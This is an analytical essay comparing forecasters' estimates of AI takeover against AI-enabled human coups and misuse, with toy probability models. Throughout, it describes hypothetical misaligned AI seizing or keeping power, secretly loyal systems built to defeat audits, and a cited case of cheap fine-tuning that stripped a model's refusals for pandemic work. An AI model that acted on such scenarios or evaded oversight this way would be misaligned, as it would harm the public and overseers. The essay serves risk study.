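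MacAskill didn't break his 3% into steps, but Lifland found a rough way to see where the two of them disagreed. MacAskill had given a 30% chance to economic growth that speeds up faster than exponentially, which Lifland took to mean transformative AI in nearly every case. Adding the 3% for takeover gives about 33% for transformative AI this century, against Lifland's 80%. If takeover happens only in futures with such AI, the two estimates for it under that condition are:

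MacAskill: 0.03 ÷ 0.33 = 0.09, or 9%.

Lifland: 0.35 ÷ 0.80 = 0.44, or 44%.

Lifland's overall estimate is about twelve times MacAskill's, because Lifland thought the technology was 2.4 times as likely and would be 4.8 times as dangerous. The difference in likelihood has probably shrunk. In 2022 even Lifland gave transformative AI only a 10–15% chance of arriving within ten years, and by November 2026 Christiano was giving superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within one year, if development didn't slow.

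Neither MacAskill nor Lifland gave a number for human-directed harm, though both gave hints about it. MacAskill wrote in the same endnote that most of the risk humanity faces comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers. Such a war could also do its damage without AI or end in an AI takeover, so most of the risk is not necessarily human-directed AI catastrophe, and some of his 3% may belong to the war scenarios. Lifland said that not much of his 35% depended on such a war.

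MacAskill's book also discusses how aligned AI could entrench the values of whoever controls it, and it covers this before takeover. Lifland called this a mistake of emphasis, because the risks from misalignment felt much larger to him given that nobody knew how to align such a system. He evidently ranked takeover well ahead of entrenchment by people, but "much larger" could mean three times as large or thirty times as large.

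MacAskill has since described takeover risk as high but not extremely high, giving 1–40% as an example. That range includes both his old estimate and Lifland's. He listed human coups and concentration of power among several other existential-scale challenges, but again gave no number.

### The same 35%, within ten years

In 2026, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research was asked on a forum for his probability of human extinction within ten years. He replied that he thought AI takeover in that time was about 35% likely.

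Lifland's 35% covers a period of 78 years, while Shlegeris's covers ten. If each risk were spread evenly over its period, which is unrealistic but makes them easier to compare, Lifland's would be about 0.6% a year and Shlegeris's about 4%. Readers who see the two figures without their deadlines could think the estimates agree.

Shlegeris added that takeover is the main reason he expects huge numbers of deaths in the next decade. He therefore ranks takeover above war and terrorism as a cause of mass death, but he could still think a coup is more likely than takeover, since a dictator who seized a country with obedient AI might kill very few people. The one-year estimate of 20% that Dellinger attributed to him doesn't show which he considers more likely, because it is defined by outcomes rather than by who causes them.

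### How AI could help a few people seize a state

Tom Davidson, of the Forethought research group in Oxford, has done the most to quantify the risk of human-directed harm. He studies AI-enabled coups, in which AI replaces people who might refuse to help.

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly outside mature democracies. He explained the pattern in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, using an idea from the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win, and a minority can carry out a coup if everyone believes that everyone else has accepted it. In a mature democracy, soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, which makes a coup very hard to start. Elected leaders who gradually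 remove the checks on their power are a more realistic danger there. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for about 40 years before it became authoritarian.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways in which advanced AI could weaken these protections.

**Singular loyalties** arise when institutions replace people with AI that openly obeys one leader, so this route requires no secrecy. A president might insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, which sounds like the normal chain of command, and a crisis abroad might leave little time to argue. Davidson thinks such an army would violate the spirit of the American constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it, since nobody wrote it with robots in mind.

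An AI with **secret loyalties** appears to serve the public or its employer but really serves one person. According to the report, the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to create one, because they may be able to shape a system that governments and armies later depend on. If AI has replaced most of the company's researchers, few people are left to notice. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that current systems are not sophisticated enough for this, and that thorough testing would probably reveal the hidden agenda.

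A few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons research. This could happen if rising costs reduce the number of leading developers, a government merges them into a single project, or one company gets far ahead of the rest once AI does its research. Inside that company, the most powerful systems might be available only to the people at the top.

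The three can reinforce one another. For example, it is much easier to create a secret loyalty in a company whose AI staff openly obey the chief executive, and exclusive access to the best AI makes that loyalty harder for outsiders to detect.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson divided the dangers differently, into military coups, groups that build their own forces, and elected leaders who dismantle democracy. These are ways someone might seize power, while secret loyalties and exclusive access are reasons AI would make that easier. Estimates for "secret loyalties" and "military coups" would therefore overlap, and adding them would count some of the risk twice.

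The report argues that countermeasures could make the danger very low if work on them starts early. These countermeasures include AI that follows the law over any one person's orders, independent audits of AI for hidden loyalties, and armed forces that buy AI from several suppliers. Davidson's probabilities, like Christiano's, therefore depend partly on what he expects people to do about the problem.

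### What Davidson's 10% counts

In July 2025, in Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), Davidson guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years was about 10%. This estimate comes from the transcript published with a rebroadcast, Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He said he would put the risk at about 2% if he ignored AI and considered only existing political trends. His estimate was higher with AI because he expected very fast progress in AI, saw almost no interest in regulating AI companies, and thought the country was doing a poor job of constraining its president.

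The host of the rebroadcast repeated both numbers in his introduction but left out the country. A listener could easily conclude that the 10% applied to the whole world.

The episode's chapter list mentions risk estimates for the next 5 and 30 years, but Davidson gave a number only for 30. Asked about five years, he said it was tough and that there was a risk, but only because AI might soon automate AI research. He said that automation might come in three years and superintelligence in four, with a few people in control of it, and that democracy could start to break down a year later. He described how a coup could happen by 2030 without saying how likely it was, so his probability could be 0.5% or 5%.

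He gave 10% again in August 2025, this time to AXRP and without a deadline. He called the figure "very made up" and said that his probability of AI takeover was about the same. When the host asked for his reasoning, he began with things he considered fairly likely. A handful of companies will develop superintelligent AI, their chief executives face few effective checks, and some of them will want a little more influence. He was less sure that a leader would go as far as an outright seizure of power, or that the plan would work technically. He suggested treating these doubts as about two steps with a 40% chance each:

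0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, or 16%.

Davidson put this at roughly 10%. He then wondered whether the number should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the government and perhaps he should add the two risks. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 19%.

Davidson didn't give separate probabilities for the three routes, or for companies and governments. He called a robot army that openly obeys the head of state the simplest route to a coup, and he thought a president could succeed with that alone. He was much less sure that exclusive access would be enough on its own. Its most obvious use would be to get loyal AI into the army and the government, which leads back to the other routes. He saw considerations on both sides of whether a coup would come from a company or a president. A company already has the best AI but has to keep its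 plan secret from employees, auditors and the armed forces for years, while a president has to win control of the AI first but can claim to be acting legitimately all along.

The 10% estimate doesn't include the risk in countries that are already autocratic, which worried him more. He thought China and Russia were at very large risk of their leaders using AI to make their power permanent, since each leader has already completed at least half the steps.

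Davidson also compared coups with takeover without giving a total. He told 80,000 Hours that secret loyalties are technically more plausible than scheming AI, because a scheming system has to acquire its hidden aims by accident and conceal them without help, while a secretly loyal one might have the support of a whole company's research effort. He and Wiblin were assuming there that people had largely solved alignment. He gave his 10% estimates in the other interviews, without that assumption.

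He told AXRP that coups should perhaps rank second in importance, behind AI takeover and ahead of terrorist attacks with AI-designed diseases. He argued that very few people want to kill everyone, but a great many want more power, and some of them will control the most powerful AI. He can consistently rank takeover above coups while giving both about a 10% probability, because importance also depends on how bad and how lasting the result would be.

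### Putting a takeover figure beside a coup figure

The table combines one-sided estimates from different forecasters by dividing each takeover figure by Davidson's 10% estimate for a coup. None of the forecasters proposed the resulting ratios.

| Takeover estimate | Period | Ratio to Davidson's 10% |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 3% | This century | 0.3 to 1 |
| Carlsmith in 2021, 5% | By 2070 | 0.5 to 1 |
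| Carlsmith in 2022, over 10% | By 2070 | Over 1 to 1 |
| Davidson, 10% | None stated | 1 to 1 |
| Lifland, 35% | By 2100 | 3.5 to 1 |
| Shlegeris, 35% | Ten years | 3.5 to 1 |

Every row uses the same coup estimate, so the ratios differ only because the takeover estimates do. A ratio that combines two people's estimates also doesn't represent the beliefs of either. For instance, Lifland's pessimism about alignment might make him doubt that a dictator could get AI to obey, so his own estimate for coups would be lower than Davidson's. It might instead be higher, because he was confident that powerful AI was coming.

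Carlsmith's 2022 estimate for takeover and Davidson's estimate for coups are both about 10%, which makes the two risks appear equally likely. That comparison is valid only if the estimates describe comparable events, and the same is true when both numbers come from a single forecaster.

The periods are the easiest part to match. Davidson's coup estimate covers 30 years and ends in 2055, while Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, so matching them means extending Davidson's by 15 years. The extra years may not add much risk, because Davidson thinks the danger will peak while AI is spreading through governments and armies. Once it has spread, AI that protects the balance of power could make a coup almost impossible unless most people wanted one.

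The events also differ in size. Carlsmith counts only cases in which nearly all of humanity loses power, whereas Davidson counts a coup in one country. To match Carlsmith's event, Davidson's estimate would have to include coups elsewhere, at least in countries strong enough to dominate the rest, and exclude American coups that don't spread abroad. An American dictator might well seek power over other countries. Forethought warns in its report that very rapid progress in AI could give one country extreme dominance over all the others, and Davidson told AXRP that a single ruler would be more likely to use it than a democracy full of competing companies and people who value their allies. But he also described a future in which China becomes a permanent AI-enabled dictatorship while the United States stays free. He called that a permanent loss for the world, though it would fall short of Carlsmith's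 event.

Carlsmith's fifth step also requires a loss of power that nobody can reverse, but a coup meets Davidson's definition on the day it succeeds. Past coups have often failed to last. Davidson mentioned one in Ghana where the new rulers were so unpopular that they ended up handing power back to a more democratic government. AI could prevent this by replacing the people whose cooperation the rulers had needed, and it could go on pursuing a ruler's goals indefinitely. That makes permanence more likely than it used to be, though not certain.

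The next table makes these adjustments in two ways. All its inputs are invented except Davidson's 10% in the first row and Carlsmith's figure, rounded down to 10%.

| | If few coups spread and last | If many do |
|---|---|---|
| Coup in the United States by 2055 | 10% | 10% |
| Extended to 2070 | 11% | 12% |
| Adding coups in other powerful countries | 13% | 20% |
| Share that becomes worldwide and permanent | One in ten | One in two |
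| Worldwide, permanent rule by a few people | 1.3% | 10% |
| Takeover to coups (calculated) | 7.7 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The share of coups that become worldwide and permanent matters most, and Davidson hasn't published an estimate of it. His own estimates of 10% for a coup and 10% for takeover have the same problem. He gave both in one conversation, so comparing them doesn't mix forecasters, but the coup estimate is about one country and the takeover estimate presumably isn't limited to one.

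The table counts every permanent world dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. Davidson thinks much would depend on the rulers, and that a ruler who let many different ideologies flourish would be far better than one who imposed a single vision. If he is right, the last percentages should be a little lower. Futures in which a leader seizes power and then loses it to the AI should count only once. Whether such a coup makes AI takeover more or less likely is a separate question.

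The two figures also come from different methods. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities, while Davidson named a number and then justified it with about two probabilities. If multiplying more probabilities produces lower estimates, as Carlsmith's critics believe, the difference in method makes the comparison understate the risk of takeover.

Finally, Davidson's 10% covers only coups. Human-directed catastrophe also includes wars fought with obedient AI and plagues that terrorists design with its help. Davidson considers AI-assisted terrorism less important than coups but gave no probability for it. The ratios of 7.7 to 1 and 1 to 1 therefore both overstate takeover's share of the total risk, by an amount that can't be calculated from either man's figures.

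## Why similar premises produce different ratios

Two people can agree on how dangerous uncontrollable AI would be, and on how likely people are to abuse AI they do control, and still disagree about which danger is greater. They only need to differ on how likely AI is to be controllable. A model with three probabilities makes this easier to see:

- *c* is the chance that powerful AI is controllable, meaning that it does what the people running it ask.
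- *t* is the chance of an AI takeover if it isn't controllable.
- *m* is the chance that people direct it to a catastrophe if it is.

The probability of takeover is then (1 − c) × t, and the probability of human-directed catastrophe is c × m. The table uses invented values of 70% for t and 15% for m, and varies only c.

| Chance that AI is controllable (c) | Takeover | Human-directed | Total | Takeover to human-directed |
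|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 7.5% | 42.5% | 4.7 to 1 |
| 70% | 21% | 10.5% | 31.5% | 2 to 1 |
| 90% | 7% | 13.5% | 20.5% | 1 to 1.9 |

Someone who moves from the top row to the bottom is more hopeful about alignment but thinks no worse of dictators or terrorists. Their estimate of human-directed catastrophe still rises, because they now think AI is more likely to do what a dictator wants. Each extra 10 points of c removes 7 points of takeover risk and adds 1.5 points of human-directed risk, so the total falls while the human share of it grows. The two risks are equal when c is t ÷ (t + m), which is about 82% here.

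The total falls only because t is larger than m. If obedient AI were more dangerous than uncontrollable AI, solving alignment would make a catastrophe more likely. Critch comes closest to this view, since his figures imply a 77% chance of extinction in futures that get past the first danger. But he attributes that risk mainly to an economy that stops needing people, rather than to anyone's orders.

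Dividing one formula by the other gives the ratio directly:

takeover ÷ human-directed = (1 − c)/c × t/m.

The term (1 − c)/c is 1 when c is 50% and one-ninth when c is 90%, so the ratio shrinks ninefold. Raising c from 90% to 95% would roughly halve the ratio, and hardly anyone could justify choosing one of those values over the other. Optimists about alignment should therefore be especially wary of quoting a ratio.

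Values of c near 90% do turn up in practice. One forum writer gave a 70% chance that ordinary training avoids catastrophic misalignment, and a 70% chance that people solve the problem if it doesn't:

0.70 + (0.30 × 0.70) = 0.91, or 91%.

The model can also use Carlsmith's and Lifland's six-step estimates. Carlsmith thought it 40% likely that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones, which corresponds roughly to a c of 60%. Multiplying the probabilities of his last three steps gives a t of about 25%. Lifland's estimates give a c of 25% and a t of about 68%. Neither published a value for m, so this table uses an invented 15% for both.

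| | c | t | Takeover | Human-directed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's steps | 60% | 25% | 10% | 9% | 1.1 to 1 |
| Lifland's steps | 25% | 68% | 51% | 4% | 14 to 1 |

These figures all assume that people have built powerful AI. Even if the two men held identical views about human misconduct, one would consider takeover and human-directed harm about equally likely, while the other would consider takeover fourteen times as likely. The difference in c multiplies the ratio by 4.5, and the difference in t by 2.8.

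The model treats control as settled once, for everyone. But one company's AI might obey while a rival's doesn't, and people could keep control of the first powerful systems and lose control of later ones. Christiano gives this later loss of control a 7% probability.

### Changing one choice at a time

Forecasters also have to decide what to count. The next table starts from the middle row above, with c at 70%, and treats it as an estimate of any permanent loss within ten years of powerful AI. Each later row changes only one thing. All the inputs are invented.

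| Choice | Takeover | Human-directed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 21% | 10.5% | 2 to 1 |
| Count only extinction | 10.5% | 2.1% | 5 to 1 |
| Count a century instead of ten years | 21% | 24.6% | 0.9 to 1 |
| Assume no special effort on alignment | 49% | 4.5% | 11 to 1 |
| Assume precautions that halve m | 21% | 5.3% | 4 to 1 |
| Add slow structural failures and call them takeover | 28% | 10.5% | 2.7 to 1 |
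| Add them and call them human-directed | 21% | 17.5% | 1.2 to 1 |

**Extinction or any permanent loss.** The extinction row rests on the assumption that half of takeovers kill everyone but only a fifth of human-directed catastrophes do, because most of those are dictatorships and a dictator usually wants people to rule. Counting only extinction therefore raises takeover's share of the risk. In Christiano's split, counting only deaths lowers takeover's share, because it removes half of his takeovers but none of his 9% for war, terrorism and similar causes, which already covered only deaths. So nobody can correct for this choice without knowing whether a forecaster worries more about coups or plagues.

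The century row assumes that all the takeover risk comes in the first ten years, much as Christiano expected. If people still control their AI after that, the row assumes a 0.3% chance each year that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe, which adds 14 percentage points over the other 90 years. This constant yearly risk is debatable, since Davidson expects the danger of a coup to peak early, in which case extending the period to a century would add much less. Allowing for the chance that nobody builds powerful AI would leave the ratio at 2 to 1.

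**How much effort to assume.** In the table, c drops to an assumed 30% without special effort on alignment. The resulting 49% for takeover is close to the 50% that both Christiano and Alexander gave for a world without such effort. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander also estimates that p(doom) differs by 20 points between a really good alignment team with years to work and plenty of computing power and a mediocre team that its company treats as an afterthought.

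None of the four forecasters has published a matching figure for human-directed catastrophe in a world where nobody tries to prevent it. The 50% therefore can't be compared directly with an ordinary estimate of misuse, which assumes some effort at prevention. Ord's estimates have the same gap. He compared humanity's course to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and said he expected people to remove one before pulling the trigger. That implies a total risk of about 1 in 3 without the response he expects, twice his published 1 in 6, but he didn't say how much of the difference comes from each danger in his table.

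**Structural failures.** The last two rows add a gradual loss of human influence that no person orders and no AI plans. It occurs in 10% of the futures where AI is controllable, which adds 7 percentage points. Counted as a separate category, it leaves the ratio at 2 to 1. If a forecaster uses only two categories, the ratio can be anywhere between 1.2 and 2.7 to 1, depending on how those 7 points are divided between AI takeover and human-directed harm.

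### When both happen in the same future

In the model, AI is either controllable or not, so no future contains both a takeover and a human-directed catastrophe. Separate estimates of the two dangers don't automatically rule out this overlap. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 20% probability to takeover and 15% to an AI-enabled coup, and treats them as independent. Both then happen in 3% of futures (0.20 × 0.15), and at least one happens in 32%.

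As with Alexander's 20% and 30%, the shared futures, in which both events happen, go to whichever danger she counts first. If she counts takeover first, the split is 20 points for takeover and 12 for coups. If she counts coups first, it is 17 to 15. She could instead assign each shared future to the event that happens earlier, but then she would also have to estimate how often each comes first. If the coup comes first in two of the three shared points, the split is 18 to 14.

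Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that learning of a successful coup would not change her 20% estimate of takeover. In the next table, the 20% and the 15% stay fixed, but the probability of takeover after a coup varies.

| Chance of takeover if there is a coup | Futures with both | Counting takeover first | Counting coups first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75% | 20 to 14.25 (1.4 to 1) | 19.25 to 15 (1.3 to 1) |
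| 20% (independent) | 3% | 20 to 12 (1.7 to 1) | 17 to 15 (1.1 to 1) |
| 40% | 6% | 20 to 9 (2.2 to 1) | 14 to 15 (0.9 to 1) |

The order in which a researcher counts coups and AI takeovers matters little if the two rarely occur together, but it can change which risk appears larger if they tend to coincide.

### Does a coup make takeover less likely?

After Forethought published its report on AI-enabled coups, a reader argued that a successful human takeover would prevent an AI takeover, because it would end the race that creates most of the danger from misaligned AI. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the report, agreed that the remaining risk would be much lower, because the coup would end the race inside that country and, if the country had a big lead, its new ruler could probably end the international race too. He also thought the coup would be evidence about alignment, since the AI systems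 would have taken over a country on someone's instructions and then handed that person the power.

But Finnveden thought that successful coups would prevent few AI takeovers, because they would mostly replace futures in which nobody would have taken over. Someone attempting a coup has to rely on the AI to seize power and can't easily have people monitor it, since most people would oppose the plan. That gives a misaligned AI an excellent opportunity to keep the power for itself. If the AI doesn't keep it, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely with or without the coup.

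The model gives the same result. If c stays at 70% and someone attempts a coup in 15% of futures, whether or not the AI is controllable, then out of 100 futures, 10.5 have an attempt with controllable AI and 4.5 have one with uncontrollable AI. All of the attempts with controllable AI succeed. In the other 4.5 futures, the AI keeps the power. It would have taken over anyway in about 3 of those, so the attempts raise the number of AI takeovers from 21 to a little over 22. None of the successful coups replaces a takeover, because they happen only where the AI is controllable.

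Another participant in the discussion doubted even the part that Finnveden had accepted. The race between countries might continue, and Finnveden conceded that his argument about ending it fails if the race is very close. A misaligned system that seized the United States through a human leader because it was convenient might keep using him for years. A coup would also mean that the world had probably neglected alignment. Almost nobody wants a coup, and the practical measures for preventing one, such as security against tampering and audits of what AI systems are really trying to do, also guard against AI takeover.

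Whether a coup is stronger evidence that people can control AI or that safeguards are poor probably depends on how it happened. A robot army that follows an illegal order after a decade of following orders is decent evidence that people can control AI. A hurried plot inside a company that has dismissed most of its human staff is better evidence of poor safeguards.

There are also reasons to expect the two dangers to rise and fall together. Forethought describes each as three steps, and the first and last are nearly the same in both. Humanity develops superhuman AI, and the AI eventually seizes power, either for itself or for a small group. The paths differ mainly in the middle step, where the AI either is misaligned and seeks power or is controlled by a few people. The participant who disagreed with Finnveden added that a would-be dictator would do many things that help misaligned AI, such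 as training systems to hide their loyalties and defeat audits, rushing them into the army, and carrying out plans that he didn't fully understand and nobody else had checked.

Some policies would raise one risk and lower the other. The same participant guessed that merging all advanced AI work into one project would make a human takeover more likely and misalignment less likely.

Attempted coups probably tend to occur alongside AI takeovers, but coups that succeed and last probably don't. A forecaster who gives 15% for "coups" should say whether she means attempted coups or lasting ones before anyone multiplies that figure by 20%.

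### Nielsen's objection to dividing the risk

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it confers, whether people or machines wield it. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that people who ask whether machines will escape human control are concentrating on the wrong thing.

Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks an AI to design a virus that spreads as easily as measles and is as deadly as Ebola. One real doomsday cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. Companies can train their AI to refuse such requests, but Nielsen doubts that this safeguard will last, because armies and many open-source developers will want AI without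 those limits and because removing them is cheap. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars on extra training to make an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

Much then depends on whether there is what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that could end humanity and is cheap and easy to make. Nobody knows of one yet. Nielsen takes seriously the counterargument that societies usually deal with new dangers as they appear, for example by screening orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and that superintelligent AI would help them do it. He expects this to work well in the short term, but he worries that superintelligence will uncover dangerous technologies faster than institutions can adapt.

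If a recipe for ruin exists, m depends heavily on how many people have powerful AI. Suppose each person or group that controls such a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it to destroy the world, and that one attempt is enough. Then m is about 1% with ten such people or groups and about 63% with a thousand. But a few people can seize power most easily when nobody else has comparable AI, so spreading the technology widely could lower the part of m that comes from coups while raising the part that comes from someone destroying the world.

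The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes raised the possibility that a single superintelligent system comes to dominate everything, in which case aligning it would be the goal. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and that the market already supplies plenty of alignment.

Nielsen also argues that alignment research brings the danger closer. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very successful product, and its success helped set off the race to superintelligence. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

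In terms of the model, this means that m rises along with c. When c went from 50% to 90% in the first table, the total fell from 42.5% to 20.5%. For alignment to do no good at all, m would have had to rise from 15% to about 39% at the same time:

0.07 + (0.90 × 0.39) = 0.42, or 42%.

That is a large increase to attribute to alignment research, since companies have many other reasons to build powerful AI. But the calculation also favors alignment research in one respect, because it assumes that the research raises c by 40 points.

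Nielsen's argument matters most for people who find AI takeover far-fetched. He thinks many of them dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe altogether for that reason. Setting t to zero in the model eliminates takeover but still leaves a 13.5% chance of human-directed catastrophe when c is 90%, so a low takeover estimate is no reason to expect a low total risk.

It is less clear that Nielsen's argument undermines the split itself. If greater power makes uncontrollable AI and obedient AI more dangerous in the same proportion, the total risk rises but the ratio stays the same. Nielsen also says that misuse and rogue AI are not a simple dichotomy, because how people approach one strongly affects the other. That is a good reason not to choose remedies from the ratio alone. But the cultist's virus and a system that nobody can switch off are still different events, and more deferential AI would make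 the first more likely and the second less likely.

### An executive's secretly loyal AI

Suppose the head of an AI company secretly has its systems trained to obey him. They pass every audit, the army buys them, and they seize the government on his orders. He extends his rule to the rest of the world and holds it for twelve years. By then, newer versions of the systems have developed their own aims, and they stop obeying him.

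If an executive uses AI to stage a coup and the AI later ends up in power, a forecaster who classifies catastrophes by who ordered the seizure of power would call this human-directed. One who classifies them by who holds power in the end would call it takeover, unless her estimate covers only ten years and the executive is still in charge when that period ends. Asking whether the AI did what its developers and users intended doesn't settle the matter, because the executive intended the coup but his engineers and the army did not.

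The executive's coup would also be classified differently in the published splits. Alexander's second step includes AI aligned to a regime with abhorrent values, so the coup belongs there. Carlsmith's estimate excludes the coup and would cover only what happens once the systems disobey. Critch's 85% would include none of these events unless everyone died.

Finnveden raised a harder version, in which the AI was never loyal. It is certain to take power eventually, but for now it keeps a human leader who believes he is in charge, because he is useful in international politics. If this counts as an AI takeover, then a genuine human takeover is good evidence that AI won't take over later. If it counts as a human takeover, then a human takeover is quite likely to be followed by an AI takeover. Finnveden pointed out that the label doesn't change who ends up with power. Forecasters could avoid much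 of this trouble by giving "a coup, then an AI takeover" a separate estimate, but none of the published splits includes one.

### The published splits side by side

The table below compares the other three splits with Christiano's, which is the most detailed. Ord and Alexander differ from him mainly in how they sort catastrophes, since their estimates of takeover risk nearly match his if we assume powerful AI exists. Critch also sorts catastrophes differently, but his split differs from Christiano's mostly because they disagree about whether people would keep their place in an economy that AI runs.

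| Split | Event | Period | Effort assumed | Categories | Remainder | Main reason it differs from Christiano's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future | Ten years from powerful AI | The efforts he expects | Takeover 22%; most people die for other reasons 9%; other mistakes 15% | An unstated part of the last 24 points | – |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | The next 100 years | The response he expects | Unaligned AI 10%; no line for misuse | Not stated; some may be inside the 10% | Misuse has no number of its own |
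| Alexander, 2026 | AI eliminates humanity, or something else permanently curtails its potential | No deadline | Companies' current efforts | AI that wants to eliminate humanity 20%; everything else 24% (calculated) | An unstated part of the 24 points | Takeovers that spare people go in the second category |
| Critch, 2024 | Extinction | Everyone dead by 2050 | Not stated; apparently the efforts he expects | Loss of control 35%; gradual handover to AI 50% | Most or all of the 50 points | He thinks slow structural failure is far more likely |

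## Probability, severity and priority

A researcher's split between AI takeover and human-directed harm gives the likelihood of each, but not how bad each would be or how much good more work on it would do. The more likely catastrophe may not be the worse one, or the one where more work would do the most good.

Likelihood and badness can be combined into an expected loss:

expected loss = probability × share of value lost.

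The share of value lost measures how much worse an outcome is than a future that goes well. A loss of 100% leaves nothing worth having, and a loss of 10% leaves a future 90% as good as it could have been.

When Davidson announced Forethought's report on coups, he wrote that the case for preventing them is strong even if a human takeover of the world is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. The two illustrative rows below assume that each kind of takeover has a 10% probability, which is also what Davidson gave for AI takeover and for a coup in the United States. The first row uses his one-tenth ratio, and the second assumes that an AI takeover is a tenth as bad as a human one.

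| Assumption | Expected loss from AI takeover | Expected loss from human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Human takeover is a tenth as bad | 10% × 100% = 10% | 10% × 10% = 1% |
| AI takeover is a tenth as bad | 10% × 10% = 1% | 10% × 100% = 10% |

The ratio of probabilities is one to one in both rows, but the ratio of expected losses changes a hundredfold.

The reader who thought that a coup would prevent an AI takeover concluded from the first row that anyone who puts the probability of AI takeover above 10% should welcome a human takeover that loses only a tenth of the future's value. Finnveden doubts that coups would prevent many AI takeovers, which greatly weakens this argument.

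Finnveden did accept the narrower point that anyone who thinks human takeover is one-tenth as bad as AI takeover has to check how a measure against coups affects the risk of AI takeover. For example, a measure that cuts the risk of human takeover by 2 percentage points does no good overall if it adds 0.2 points to the risk of AI takeover. If AI takeover is instead one-tenth as bad as human takeover, the same measure does a hundred times more good than harm. Finnveden expected the side effects to vary a lot from one measure to another.

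### How many people an AI takeover would kill

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that about half of the people alive at the time would die in an AI takeover. This is an average over many possible takeovers, some of which kill nearly everyone and some hardly anyone. He puts the chance of literal extinction within 300 years at about 25%, and divides it among three causes:

- Industrial expansion (15%). The AI builds so much, so fast, that it boils the oceans or takes the planet apart for materials.
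- An AI that actively wants to kill people, or to alter them so much that it amounts to killing them (4%).
- The takeover itself, if killing people makes it easier to win or to keep power (about 5%).

In the 75% of takeovers without extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die on average:

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) = 0.51, or about half.

Greenblatt gives industrial expansion only a 15% chance of killing people, because the AI would give up so little by sparing them. He thinks sparing them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so an AI that cared about people even slightly might do it. He thinks it 85% likely that the AI has some such motive, and 20% likely that a small motive isn't enough, perhaps because several AI systems are racing each other or because the AI never gets around to something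 so unimportant to it. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that people survive the expansion for this reason.

One reader accepted the structure of this argument but put the chance that an AI would care about humans even a little at no more than 10–15%. The reader argued that a lot of alignment work would have to succeed for an AI to value living humans rather than some poor imitation of them, and doubted there would be a takeover if that work succeeded. Putting the reader's number into Greenblatt's calculation lowers the 70% to about 10%.

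John Clark Levin, writing on the forum LessWrong, argued that an AI takeover is unlikely to kill about half of humanity. He expects either few deaths or the death of nearly everyone, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to kill the rest. He compares society's defences to hospitals in a pandemic, which keep deaths low until they are overwhelmed. He gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

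Levin says this comes to about 89% expected deaths if there is a takeover. The sum works only if the 63% stands for futures without one. Taking 50% as the average for the middle group:

((0.29 × 1) + (0.08 × 0.5)) ÷ 0.37 = 0.89, or 89%.

If some of the 63% were bloodless takeovers, the figure would be lower. Levin and Greenblatt therefore disagree partly about whether an AI could take over without killing many people. Christiano thought that in about half of takeovers the AI would not kill many people, at least for the first ten years.

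MacAskill is more hopeful than either. In the discussion under Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), he estimated that if AI disempowers humanity, the human species has a more than 50% chance, and maybe 80% or more, of surviving past 2100.

Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about these numbers should change what anyone does, and Levin agrees. Survivors would still be powerless, and the AI would decide what happens to the rest of the universe. Greenblatt's estimates imply that a takeover would kill about half of humanity, but it could destroy nearly all the value of the long-run future even if nobody died. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today should give the death toll more weight, and the comparison with human takeover then depends on how many people a dictator would kill. If a dictator killed 5% of humanity,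 a figure invented for illustration, AI takeover would be ten times as deadly.

### How bad a human ruler would be

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander argues that things would probably go fine even after most successful coups. A completely secure dictator in a world of abundance would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, and most people aren't that sadistic. As humanity spread to other stars, most people would also live too far away for him to control, because his orders couldn't travel faster than light.

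Distance between stars may not limit the power of a ruler with superintelligent AI, who could send machines ahead to claim other stars before anyone else settled them, or send loyal AI along with the settlers. Most people may not be very sadistic, but the few who try to take over the world may be more sadistic than most. The researcher David Althaus thinks solving alignment would not necessarily lead to a good future, mainly because of fanatical ideologies and malevolent personality traits such as psychopathy and sadism.

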